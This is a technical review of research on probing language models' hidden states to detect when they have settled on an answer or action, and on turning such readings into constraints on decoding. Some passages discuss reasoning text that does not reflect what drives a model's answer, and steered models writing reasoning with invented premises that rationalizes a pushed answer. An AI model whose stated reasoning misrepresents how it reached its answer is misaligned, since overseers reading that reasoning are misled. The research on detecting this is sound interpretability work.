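# Reading a language model's commitments from its hidden states and using them as constraints on decoding

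## What are hidden states, probes, commitments and constraints?

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes the probability of each token in a fixed vocabulary coming next. Tokens are short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks. To write, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 runs. The procedure for picking tokens is called decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

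A language model computes many intermediate numbers as it turns input text into output probabilities. Researchers can record these numbers and train small classifiers on them to predict what the model will write. If a classifier can identify the answer a model has settled on before that answer appears in the text, a program could use the prediction to stop generation early or to detect text that contradicts it.

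### Layers and hidden states

The network is a stack of layers. For each token the model holds a vector, meaning a list of numbers, and every layer adds something to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update in one line:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention term + feed-forward term

Here h_ℓ, the hidden state, is the token's vector after layer ℓ. The attention term brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens. The feed-forward term depends only on the token's own vector. After the last layer, the model normalizes the final token's hidden state and multiplies it by a large matrix to get one score per vocabulary entry. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one.

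The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta used in much of this research, has the same dimensions. A 200-token prompt therefore produces 6,400 hidden states, one per token at each layer, or about 26 million numbers. Attention lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's state can reflect the whole text. Researchers therefore usually look there for signs of what comes next.

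Many recent models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token in it becomes input for later tokens, so the reasoning can shape the answer. But the text is not guaranteed to mention every influence on the answer, and sometimes it omits some.

### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from hidden states while the model itself stays fixed. The simplest kind is linear:

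p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The vector h is a hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The sigmoid converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose hidden states had two numbers instead of 4,096, and the probe had to predict whether the model will answer "yes". If w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the state h = (2, 1) scores 3×2 + 4×1 − 5 = 5, and the probe's probability of "yes" is sigmoid(5) = 0.993. The state (0, 1) scores −1, which gives a probability of 0.27, and the state (1, 0.5) scores zero, which gives 0.5. All the states that score zero lie on a straight line, and w points at a right angle to it, from "no" towards "yes", which is why researchers also speak of a probe's direction.

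The weights are learned from labelled examples. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, had Llama 3.1 8B write out its reasoning before answering multiple-choice questions. They recorded the state of the prompt's last token at layer 18 and labelled it with the option the model eventually picked. The labels came from the model's own output, so nobody had to label anything by hand, and fewer than a thousand examples were often enough. Training then adjusts w and b to minimize the average loss, where the loss for each example is −log(probability given to the true label). In the toy case, the loss for the state (2, 1) is 0.007 if the model said "yes" and 5.007 if it said "no", so confident mistakes dominate the average.

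Researchers must test a probe on examples it was not trained on. With 4,096 weights and only 900 examples, a linear probe can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Penalizing large weights in the training loss, as *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) does, reduces this problem but does not remove it. Researchers therefore set aside part of the data for testing or use cross-validation, in which they split the data into, say, five parts and test on each part after training on the other four. Information is *decodable* if a probe can recover it from the hidden states of held-out examples.

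### What counts as a good score

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that a probe gets right. It means little without the base rate, which is the accuracy a predictor can reach while ignoring the hidden state. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained probes to predict which of five ingredients a Llama 3.1 8B model would leave out of a recipe. On 100 held-out dishes, a linear probe at layer 8 was right 77.4% of the time, but this accuracy reflected nothing about the particular dish, because guessing each ingredient's most common label also averages 77.4%. For example, the recipes left out heavy cream for 94% of the dishes and garlic for only 19%, so always predicting that cream is left out and garlic is included is right 94% and 81% of the time. The probe looks informative only when compared with the 65.0% scored by guessing the single most common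 label for every ingredient.

Accuracy also depends on the threshold between "yes" and "no", usually p = 0.5. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC) doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Matthews correlation coefficient summarizes all four kinds of right and wrong prediction, and is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect classifier. Neither measure rises merely because one label is common. A program that acts on a probe's output still needs a threshold, which even a high AUC does not provide.

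Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Decodability* that even an excellent probe score shows only that information is available in the hidden state, not how much it shapes that state. For instance, a probe for grammatical category may succeed because the state encodes which word is present and most words belong to one category. Testing whether the model *uses* what a probe reads requires a different kind of experiment.

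### Attention probes

A linear probe reads one token's state, and in a long chain of thought that state may not contain the information the probe needs. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) tests probes that predict the final answer of DeepSeek-R1, a large open reasoning model, on four-option questions from points throughout its reasoning. The best linear probe reached 31.85% accuracy, where chance was 28%, while an attention probe, which combines the states of many tokens, reached 87.98%.

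An attention probe looks at all the tokens so far and learns which ones to rely on. It has an extra trained vector q, and it gives token j the weight

a_j = exp(q·h_j) / Σ_k exp(q·h_k)

The probe then averages the hidden states with these weights and applies a linear classifier to the average. If three tokens have q·h equal to 0, 0 and 3, their weights are about 0.05, 0.05 and 0.91, so the average comes almost entirely from the third token's hidden state. With four answer options, the classifier produces four scores, and a softmax replaces the sigmoid.

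Boppana and colleagues explain the gap by saying that no single token's state carries the final answer all the way through. The information appears at particular tokens, and a probe that can search for those tokens finds it. The same kind of probe scored 28.24% when trained on random labels, so the extra flexibility did not produce the result by itself.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on probes for Google's models, shows that attention probes can be fast enough to run while a model writes. Every new token changes all the weights, but the probe can update its result by adding one term to the sum in the numerator and one to the sum in the denominator.

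### Three kinds of commitment

In this report, a commitment is an answer, action or requirement that the model's further output will follow unless something changes it, whether or not the model has intentions.

One kind of commitment is the answer a model would give if its reasoning were interrupted now. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) measures this by cutting a chain of thought after each sentence, adding a phrase that prompts the model for its final answer, and recording the result. It then compares each result with the answer the same model gives after its full reasoning, whether or not that answer is correct.

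A model can also be committed to an action. For example, an assistant asked whether to take an umbrella tomorrow will either call a weather service or reply from the information it already has. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, study this choice in models that reason before they act. They train probes on the hidden state just before the first reasoning token and at later points to predict whether the model will call a tool, using what the model actually did as the label.

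The hardest kind to define is a requirement that the model treats as binding. It may come from a user's instruction, from training or from the situation. Agarwal trained Llama 3.1 8B to leave garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar out of its recipes without stating the ban in a prompt. In an example of a requirement that comes from the situation, a person 50 metres from a car wash asks whether to walk or drive there. They should drive because the car has to be at the car wash, but *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that most models recommend walking.

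A model that says "drive" may still not have treated the requirement as binding, since it may favour driving in any walk-or-drive question. Li and colleagues test for this by changing the scenario so that the person only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash. The car can then stay at home, and a model whose answer depended on the requirement should now say "walk". On 100 such pairs of everyday scenarios, ten models still chose the more cautious action in 12–39% of trials where it was no longer needed, compared with about 10% for human raters. One can check a commitment to an answer or an action by observing what the model does, but checking a commitment to a requirement involves removing the requirement and seeing whether the output changes.

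### Committing, knowing and being right

A model may not act on information in its hidden state, as Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) show in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. They asked four small models each question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary if the model failed at least once. Then they offered the tool and observed whether the model used it. On arithmetic, the models' tool use didn't match their need in 26.5–54.0% of cases.

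Cheng and colleagues also trained two linear probes, one for "a tool is necessary" and one for "the model will call a tool". In the two models whose errors they traced case by case, the necessity probe was correct in most of the mismatches, but the model did the opposite. The hidden state therefore contained information about whether a tool was needed, but this information did not determine the model's action, so only the probe for the call reads a commitment.

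Whether a model's commitment is correct is a separate question. Ashok and May could often predict which option a model would choose, but their probes failed to predict whether the choice would be wrong. This is unsurprising, because a model that lacks a fact has little in its hidden states to indicate that the fact is missing.

Studies define commitment differently. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) usefully separates being able to give the correct answer when asked from having a stable answer, but it counts an answer as stable only if it *stays correct* at every later checkpoint. A model that fixes on a wrong number in its second sentence therefore never commits by that measure, though it commits early by the measure of Scalena and colleagues. Their measure is the one that matters for controlling text, because a program that reads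 a commitment during generation has no access to the correct answer.

### Constraints on decoding

A constraint is a condition that an output must satisfy. Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ChopChop*, define it for ordinary constrained decoding as a yes-or-no test Φ on a finished text. While the text is still growing, the program asks whether *some* continuation would pass:

completable(text so far) = there is a continuation such that Φ(text so far + continuation) is true

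The program rules out tokens that would make the answer "no" by applying a mask, which sets their probabilities to zero and scales up the rest. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) gives a simple example from JSON, a common data format in which only a quotation mark or a closing brace may follow an opening brace. If the model gave these two tokens probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, masking would raise them to 0.75 and 0.25.

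The test can cover more than punctuation. Nagy and colleagues ask for a sum of odd integers with an even total. Once the model has written "1+2", it can't write another "+", because that would make the even number 2 one of the terms. It can write another "2", since the text can still become "1+221". However, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a valid completion exists when the conditions concern a program's meaning, so real systems approximate. A grammar mask also guarantees only the form of the output. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that a program can obey every rule of its language and still compute the wrong thing.

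According to *GrammarRL* (2026), masking works for any constraint whose allowed next tokens can be worked out step by step from the text so far. It does not work for the constraint "stay consistent with what you have decided". The sentence "The answer is C" satisfies this constraint if the model had settled on C but violates it if the model had settled on B, and a program that checks only the text cannot distinguish the two cases. The text so far does determine a given model's hidden states, and so whatever decision they encode, but no grammar computes that decision. To apply the constraint, one must first read the decision by running the model and either probing its hidden states or interrupting it and forcing an answer.

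Hence a proposal in three steps:

1. Read the commitment. A probe reports, say, a 97% probability that the model has settled on option B.
2. State it as a constraint that a person or a program can check: "the final answer is B".
3. Use the constraint to check or guide the text. A program can stop the reasoning and return B, mask the other letters where the answer goes, or flag a draft that ends in C. Masking is easy for a single letter or a tool call. Three paragraphs that argue for C without naming it contain no forbidden token, and there the program has to judge whole passages against the statement.

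## How can one tell when a model has settled on an answer?

To train a probe for commitment, researchers need hidden states labelled "settled" or "not settled", but a model's text does not provide these labels. A model may write "so the answer is 18" long after its answer stopped changing, or write it and retract it two sentences later. Researchers therefore get the labels by interrupting the reasoning at many points and forcing an answer.

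### Forcing an answer after every sentence

The method goes back to Lanham and colleagues (2023), and *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) gives a clear version of it. The researchers cut the model's reasoning off at successive points. At each cut, they append the marker that normally ends the reasoning and the opening words of an answer, which the model then completes. This gives a series of answers A_0, ..., A_n, where A_0 is the answer with no reasoning and A_n is the answer with all of it.

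The details vary with the type of question. Boppana and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, so they could give DeepSeek-R1 the start of a field named "answer" and let it write a single token. Scalena and colleagues also wanted to cover problems with open answers, so after each sentence they cut the text, appended "Therefore, the final answer is" and an opening bracket, and let the model write up to 64 tokens. The program that compares these answers with the final one accepts equivalent forms, such as 3/2 and 1.5.

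They also record a confidence p_i after sentence i, which is the probability of the most likely first token of the forced answer. The threshold for high confidence lies halfway between the confidence without any reasoning and the confidence with all of it:

τ = p_0 + ½(p_n − p_0)

Each sentence then gets one of three labels:

- *no-guess* if p_i is at or below τ
- *mid-guess* if p_i is above τ but the forced answer differs from the final one
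- *final-guess* if p_i is above τ and the forced answer matches the final one

The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise, p_i − p_(i−1).

Suppose a model has to count the two-digit numbers that contain the digit 7. The confidences below are invented.

| i | Sentence | Forced answer | p_i | Rise | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no reasoning) | 20 | 0.20 | | no-guess |
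| 1 | Two-digit numbers run from 10 to 99. | 20 | 0.24 | +0.04 | no-guess |
| 2 | Ten of them start with 7 and nine end with 7. | 19 | 0.62 | +0.38 | mid-guess |
| 3 | But some number could be in both groups. | 19 | 0.35 | −0.27 | no-guess |
| 4 | Only 77 is, so I subtract one. | 18 | 0.93 | +0.58 | final-guess |
| 5 | Let me check that against a list. | 18 | 0.95 | +0.02 | final-guess |
| 6 | The list has 18 numbers. | 18 | 0.96 | +0.01 | final-guess |

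The threshold is 0.20 + ½(0.96 − 0.20) = 0.58, and the boundary is sentence 4. Both the threshold and the labels depend on the finished reasoning, so the boundary can't be computed while the model is still writing. The definition also doesn't guarantee that the boundary leads to the final answer, since the largest rise could belong to a mid-guess. But in the texts that Scalena and colleagues used for a later test, the answer forced at the boundary always matched the final one.

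### How sharp is the boundary, and how early does it come?

Scalena and colleagues studied three open models: gpt-oss-20b from OpenAI, Qwen3-14B from Alibaba and gemma-4-26B-A4B from Google. They tested the models on competition mathematics (MATH-500 and the harder AIME 2025), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and graduate-level science questions with four options (GPQA-Diamond).

Confidence tends to rise in one large jump rather than gradually. In 3,119 reasoning texts by gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The position of the jump depends more on the model than on the task. The jump came after 13–23% of the reasoning tokens in gemma-4 and after 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b. After the boundary, confidence stayed above the threshold in every text analysed.

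It is hard to tell from the wording when a model has settled on an answer. Models begin sentences with "wait" or "but" about as often after the boundary as before it. In Qwen3-14B, for example, roughly 12% of sentences begin with "but" both before and after it.

To test whether the later text matters, Scalena and colleagues took gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME 2025, shifted a share of the numbers up or down by one to five, and forced the model to answer again. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers in the text up to the boundary, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. When they changed 50% of the numbers, the answer stayed the same in 27% of runs for the text up to the boundary and 72% for the text after it.

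This comparison is somewhat lopsided. When Scalena and colleagues corrupted the later text, they left the earlier text intact, so the model could still read the correct working. But they deleted everything after the earlier text when they corrupted that, so the model had no chance to notice and fix the error. When half of the numbers in the later text were wrong, the answer also changed in 28% of runs, so it seems too strong to call this text "epiphenomenal", as they do, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. Their results do show that the later text rarely changes the answer when left as the model wrote it.

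The results also come from a selected set of texts. Scalena and colleagues dropped every text in which the model was already right without reasoning, and every text in which the full reasoning raised confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. The first filter removes many cases in which the answer is readable before any reasoning, so the boundary may come earlier in ordinary use than in these results. The second filter guarantees a large total rise in confidence, but doesn't guarantee that one sentence produces most of it. The second filter also removes most texts that end in a wrong answer, so the study provides little evidence about how models settle on mistakes.

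In a model that writes numbers one digit at a time, 18 and 19 both start with the token "1", so a high p_i could belong to either answer. Scalena and colleagues therefore used a third filter to discard texts whose answers share a first token, including any like the example above. This filter removed about 9% of texts on average, but 57% of gemma-4's on AIME 2025.

### A probe trained on forced answers

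Labelling a text of 100 sentences takes 101 forced answers, which is far too slow to do during generation. Scalena and colleagues therefore trained an attention probe to predict the three labels. The probe runs at the end of each sentence, covers only a window of recent reasoning, and takes the hidden state of the sentence's last token as a separate input. The best window was 256 tokens for gpt-oss-20b and 64 for gemma-4 and Qwen3-14B. The best layer was the last one in gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4, and one about 90% of the way up in Qwen3-14B.

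The probe was trained on half of the MATH-500 questions and tested on other MATH-500 questions and on the three tasks not used in training. It "fires" when it predicts final-guess for two sentences in a row.

| Model | Task | Detected | Fired before the boundary | Never fired | Median tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | MATH-500 | 92% | 6% | 0% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-20b | new tasks | 69–97% | 3–20% | 0% | 6–35% |
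| gemma-4 | MATH-500 | 62% | 16% | 25% | 55% |
| gemma-4 | new tasks | 98–99% | 0% | 1–2% | 40–44% |
| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 48% |
| Qwen3-14B | new tasks | 78–98% | 0–21% | 0–2% | 13–55% |

The probe transfers fairly well to new tasks, which suggests that it isn't just recognizing the style of MATH-500 solutions. Its timing is less impressive, since it fired exactly at the boundary in only 4–27% of MATH-500 texts, with a median delay of 9–30% of the reasoning. Scalena and colleagues define detection as firing within two sentences of the boundary. But in their appendix, the rates for detection, early firing and no firing add up to about 100%, so later firings also seem to count as detections.

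Stopping the reasoning earlier saves tokens but can lower accuracy. To measure this trade-off, Scalena and colleagues stopped the reasoning when the probe fired and forced an answer. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b was right 80% of the time with its full reasoning. Stopping at the first final-guess prediction (k = 1) gave about 71% accuracy, which is 89% of the full-reasoning accuracy, and saved 39% of the reasoning tokens. Waiting for five such predictions in a row (k = 5) gave about 78%, or 98% of the full-reasoning accuracy, and saved 26% of the tokens.

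Early stopping worked less well on some of the new tasks. It did worst on the ZebraLogic puzzles, where accuracy fell from 97% to 86% for a saving of only 6%. The probe still beat the only other stopping rule in the comparison, which always stopped at a fixed percentage of the text.

The paper's abstract gives savings of "up to 55%", which is the median saving for gemma-4 on MATH-500. In that test, the probe never fired in 25% of texts and fired too early in 16%. Qwen3-14B also reaches 55% on its best new task. The conclusion says "up to 35%", which matches gpt-oss-20b. For gemma-4 on MATH-500, the appendix has much better results than the table above, with 95% detected, 5% early and none missed, and the paper does not explain the difference. The gpt-oss-20b results are a better guide to what the method achieves, because they report the loss in accuracy alongside each saving.

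However, high detection rates cannot show that the labels are right. The probe was trained on labels from forced answers, so at best it predicts the label a forced answer would give, including any errors that forcing introduces.

### Forcing can produce an answer the model has not settled on

A model forced to answer will write something even if it has not reached a conclusion. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) took saved reasoning texts by two models on three mathematics benchmarks and forced answers at the same points with two differently worded prompts. The prompts produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning and 16% of the time in the final third. Across all 46,360 points, they produced correct answers almost equally often.

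Asking a model repeatedly with the same wording does not reliably show whether it has settled on an answer. In one text, ten consecutive forced answers were 37, but the model later reached the correct answer, 46. Mo and colleagues looked at 1,500 texts from the same model and found the first point in each where three successive forced answers agreed. That answer was right 50.5% of the time, while the finished reasoning was right 90.7% of the time. Two people examined 134 cases in which the forced answers agreed but were wrong. They judged that the model had settled on the wrong answer in 24.6% of these cases, that it had not yet converged on any answer in 56.7%, and that the rest were artefacts of the answer format.

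Mo and colleagues then tried 3,520 stopping rules based on agreement, and none met the limits on accuracy and savings they had set in advance. A rule called DEER, which stops when the model is confident in a trial answer, met every limit. At a saving of 28%, DEER lowered accuracy by 0.5 percentage points, while the best agreement rule lowered it by 6.0.

This partly supports the labels of Scalena and colleagues, which require high confidence as well as a match with the final answer. An answer like 37 above could never be labeled final-guess, however often the model repeated it. During generation, though, the final answer is unknown, so the probe has to distinguish a confident mid-guess from a final one without that comparison. DEER is also a baseline for such probes. It reads no hidden states, so a probe used for early stopping is worthwhile only if it is more accurate than DEER or uses less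 compute.

### Forcing can also hide an answer

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that on forecasting questions, an answer forced before any reasoning matched the model's most common freely reasoned answer 67% of the time. Interrupting a calculation can do much more damage. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* tested two versions of a model, from different stages of its training, on 100 addition problems. With no reasoning, they got 99% and 98% right. When they were given two-thirds of a written solution and then forced to answer, accuracy fell to 17–22%. With the complete solution, it was 89–96%. Both versions could solve nearly all the problems without reasoning, so a wrong answer forced partway through a solution does not show that the model was unable to give the right one.

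Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, compared forced answers with free continuations. They took the first 10% of a reasoning text, let the model continue it eight times, and counted how often it reached the correct answer. With Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, at least six of the eight continuations were correct for 70% of the problems, while forced answers from the same starting points were correct for 34%.

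The wrong answers often look like unfinished work. One problem was to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... + 99 − 100, which is −50, and the forced answer was 50. Another was to apply f(x) = 2^x four times, starting from 1, and take the square root of the result. The correct answer is 256, but the forced answer was 4, the value after two applications. Wang and Zhu classified 208 such failures and found that 30% were intermediate values, 11% were slips such as a wrong sign, and the remaining 59% were outputs of one or two characters.

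This casts some doubt on how Scalena and colleagues interpret mid-guesses, which they treat as hypotheses that the model considers and then revises. They found that separate attempts at the same problem tend to produce the same mid-guesses, with a median overlap of 0.71 on a scale where 1 means identical sets. But intermediate values would also recur across attempts, because different solutions to a problem often pass through the same steps.

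The wording of the forced answer matters here as well. Wang and Zhu tried five wordings on 100 problems, and Qwen3-32B's accuracy ranged from 5% to 41%, compared with 80% for free continuations. They also give a simple bound that relates the gap to the disturbance:

P_free(correct) − P_forced(correct) ≤ d_TV(P_free, P_forced)

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any one event. "The answer is correct" is one such event, so the gap can't exceed the distance. With the wording closest to that of Scalena and colleagues, forced answers were right 35% of the time, so the distance is at least 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. The added words therefore greatly change what the model writes next. The effect fades as the reasoning proceeds, and after 70% of the text the gap is only about 5 percentage points.

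A model that can solve a problem will usually reach the right answer from an early point in its reasoning, whether or not it has settled on that answer. Wang and Zhu's own controls therefore cast doubt on their conclusion that the model "knows" the answer early and can't yet say it. When Qwen3-32B solved the same problems from scratch eight times, the majority answer was right 87.6% of the time, and continuing from the first 10% of the reasoning raised this only to 89.0%. The continuations were also about as long as the reasoning that remained, so the model was still working through the problem. The earlier reasoning helps more when the model continues from a later point. On GPQA-Diamond, the first half of the reasoning raised the accuracy of the larger model GPT-OSS-120B by 8.8 percentage points.

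A forced answer may therefore be only a placeholder, or it may miss an answer that the model is about to reach. Both errors are most common early in the reasoning. A high-confidence forced answer late in the text is much better evidence that the model has settled.

### Comparing the probabilities of possible answers

One can also avoid generating a forced answer. If a question has only two possible answers, the model itself assigns a probability to writing each of them at any point in its text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, build a definition of commitment on these probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, they compute after each token t

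δ_t = log P(yes | text so far) − log P(no | text so far)

where P(yes) adds up the probabilities of several phrasings, such as a final line reading "Verdict: yes". Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.0008 and "no" a probability of 0.0001. Both are tiny, because the model still has other lines to write first, but "yes" is eight times as likely. Then δ is log 8, or about 2.08, and sigmoid(2.08) = 0.89 is the share of the combined probability that goes to "yes".

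The model has settled at the earliest token that meets three conditions:

1. The favoured answer is the one the model eventually gives.
2. |δ_t| is at least 2, so the favoured answer has at least 88% of the combined probability.
3. The favoured answer does not change again before the verdict appears.

The *lead* is the number of tokens between this point and the verdict. Simply letting the model continue would not measure the lead, because Zhang and colleagues use greedy decoding. A model that decodes greedily always completes its own text the same way, so it would seem committed at every starting point.

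They tested the small model Qwen3-4B on questions such as whether a + b + c + d is even, with a fixed five-line template for the answer. On average, the model settled on its answer 17–31 tokens before writing it, depending on the task and the wording. In the hardest task, comparing two sums, the model gave ten wrong answers and had settled on eight of them before writing them. Like the boundary of Scalena and colleagues, this measure tracks the answer the model will give, whether or not it is correct.

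In the parity tasks, the length of the lead is weak evidence of early commitment, because the template has the model write "even" or "odd" on the line before the verdict, which in effect states the answer. The median lead in these tasks was only 9–10 tokens. In a second run with stricter templates, the average lead fell to 3.5–4.7 tokens for the parity tasks and 13.7 for the comparison task. The comparison task gives better evidence, since a lead of 3.5 tokens may be little more than the distance from "even" to "yes".

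The definition can also be applied only after the text is complete, because the first and third conditions depend on the rest of the text. Zhang and colleagues tried a simple rule that works during generation and stops once |δ| reaches 2 and the last three tokens favour the same answer. On the parity tasks, the favoured answer at that point matched the eventual one 51–52% of the time, which is close to guessing. Rules that they tuned on other examples were 90–100% correct on 19–29 held-out texts per task. But these rules also required the model to be a certain fraction of the way through the template, such as 65%, and free-form reasoning has no template for measuring progress.

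A linear probe could recover δ from the hidden state at layer 21, with correlations of 0.93–0.96 on held-out examples. When Zhang and colleagues left one version of the prompt out of training and tested the probe on it, the correlation fell to 0.44. The hidden states clearly contain the preference, but a probe trained on one prompt format may not recover it from another.

### Favouring an answer without committing to it

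A model can also give an answer considerable probability and then write something else. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, studied this in short factual questions, where models trained to follow instructions usually answer with their first token. They add up the probabilities of all first tokens that could begin an accepted name for the correct answer:

P_mass = Σ P(v), summed over every first token v of an accepted name

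In one example the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gives a total probability of 0.50 to different ways of starting it, including 0.24 for "Saint", 0.13 for "C" and 0.12 for "St". But "Mos", presumably the start of "Moscow", has 0.31, more than any single variant, so the model writes "Mos" under greedy decoding even though the correct answer is more probable overall.

Yeom and colleagues call it a commitment failure when P_mass is at least 0.2 and the model still answers wrongly. In nine models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, these failures made up 16–47% of wrong answers, and the share rose with model size. But these figures overstate how often a model favours the right answer. In about 80% of the failures, the model began with an accepted first token and then went wrong, for example by writing "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" does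 not show that the model favoured Adam Smith. The clearer cases, in which the first token was already wrong, made up 3–10% of wrong answers.

The cathedral example is not typical, even among these clearer cases. On average, the wrong token was at least as probable as all the correct variants together. In the largest instruction-trained models it was about 1.5 times as probable, and the correct answer was no longer split between spellings, so splitting does not explain those failures. But split probability does matter in smaller models. In one model with 9 billion parameters, the most probable correct token had an average probability of 0.26 in the failures and 0.78 in correct answers that also had a P_mass of at least 0.2.

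This is a problem for any measure that relies on a single token, including the confidence p_i. In the cathedral example, p_i would be 0.31, the probability of "Mos", even though another answer had half of the probability in total. Adding up the probabilities of each answer's different spellings would fix this, but Yeom and colleagues took their list of spellings from the known correct answer, which a program running alongside the model would not have. They suggest grouping the most probable tokens by meaning instead, but have not yet tried it.

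## Is the answer already there before the reasoning is written?

Scalena and colleagues looked for the commitment boundary only in texts where the model did not answer correctly without reasoning. In the cases they left out, a probe might detect the final answer before the model writes anything. If so, a program could skip the reasoning, and people who read it to learn how the model reached its answer could be misled. Some studies find such early answers and others find none, but the two groups mostly tested different kinds of task.

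### Reading yes or no from the end of the prompt

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, tested five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) on four yes-or-no tasks. The model decides whether a sentence about history contains an anachronism, whether a social act is acceptable, whether a sentence about sports is plausible, or whether a statement follows from a short ordering puzzle. Every prompt ends with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe reads the hidden state at the final colon.

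The probe needs no gradual training. Cox and colleagues took 500 prompts per task, let the model reason and answer, and averaged the hidden states separately for the two answers:

μ_yes = average state of the prompts that the model went on to answer "yes"

μ_no = average state of the prompts that the model went on to answer "no"

w = μ_yes − μ_no

score(h) = (h·w) / (|h| |w|)

The score is the cosine of the angle between a new state and the direction w. It is 1 if the state points the same way as w and −1 if it points the opposite way. The table gives the AUC of this score on 500 held-out prompts, along with three measures of how much the written reasoning matters. The ranges are across the five models.

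| Task | Average accuracy gain from reasoning | Probe AUC | Answers that change without the reasoning | Answers that change with wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1 point | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acts | 0 points | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 9 points | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Ordering puzzles | 10 points | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

Cox and colleagues picked the layer with the best test score, which inflates these AUCs slightly, but the results for anachronisms and social acts are still striking. Gemma 2 2B answers only 77% of the anachronism questions correctly, yet the probe predicts its answers with an AUC of 0.997. A probe that detected only the *correct* answer would reach about 0.77 if the model's mistakes were spread evenly over both answers. The state at the colon therefore contains the answer this model will give, even when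 that answer is wrong.

An answer that a probe can read this early may still change if the reasoning argues against it. For the last two columns, Cox and colleagues took 50 correct answers per model and task and replaced the reasoning with either an ellipsis or a lightly edited version that implied the opposite answer. On anachronisms, the models nearly always kept their answer when the reasoning was removed, but switched in most cases when the edited reasoning implied the opposite.

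Cox and colleagues explain the weak probes on ordering puzzles by saying that the models solve these puzzles while writing. The averages in the table only partly support this, because reasoning helps almost as much on the sports questions, where the probes do much better. Among the models tested on the puzzles, Gemma 2 9B gains the most from reasoning (24 points) and has the best probe, while Gemma 2 2B gains nothing and has the worst. The puzzle probes may also be weak partly because of the method. Cox and colleagues think that w captures general concepts such as "implausible", which recur across sports questions. Whether "Ada finished first" is true depends on the facts of one puzzle, and a direction averaged over hundreds of puzzles could miss it.

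### Pushing the model towards the other answer

To test whether the direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues steered the models. At every token after the prompt, they added a multiple of w to the hidden state at the probe's layer:

h_t → h_t + αw

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". They applied this to questions the model had answered correctly, always pushing towards the wrong answer, with |α| up to 20. As a control, they added random vectors of the same length, perpendicular to w.

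Steering along w flipped more than half of the answers, and in every case it flipped more than steering along random vectors did. The difference was largest in Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, which the random vectors disturbed least. This comparison is more informative than the flip rate alone, because a model reduced to guessing on a yes-or-no question also changes its answer half the time, and the flip rate for random vectors did level off at about 50%.

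Cox and colleagues then had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini judge the reasoning that led to the flipped answers. Some of the reasoning relies on an invented premise. Asked whether "telling on people" is appropriate, one steered model equated it with whistleblowing, called it commendable and answered yes. In other cases, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. One model wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stand and then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

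In a random sample of 200 texts, GPT-5-mini found only invented premises in 47, only an unsupported conclusion in 40, and both faults in 108. Some texts with both faults were close to gibberish. Cox and colleagues argue that the invented premises are too well chosen to come from a general breakdown of reasoning. This is persuasive for texts like the whistleblowing one, but some breakdown probably contributed, because over half the sample had both faults and that share grew as the push got stronger.

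A bigger problem is that the steering continued through the tokens that state the answer, so it could have changed the answer directly there, as Cox and colleagues acknowledge. In that case, we would expect conclusions that the reasoning doesn't support. To show that an early answer carries through the reasoning, researchers would have to stop steering before the model states its conclusion.

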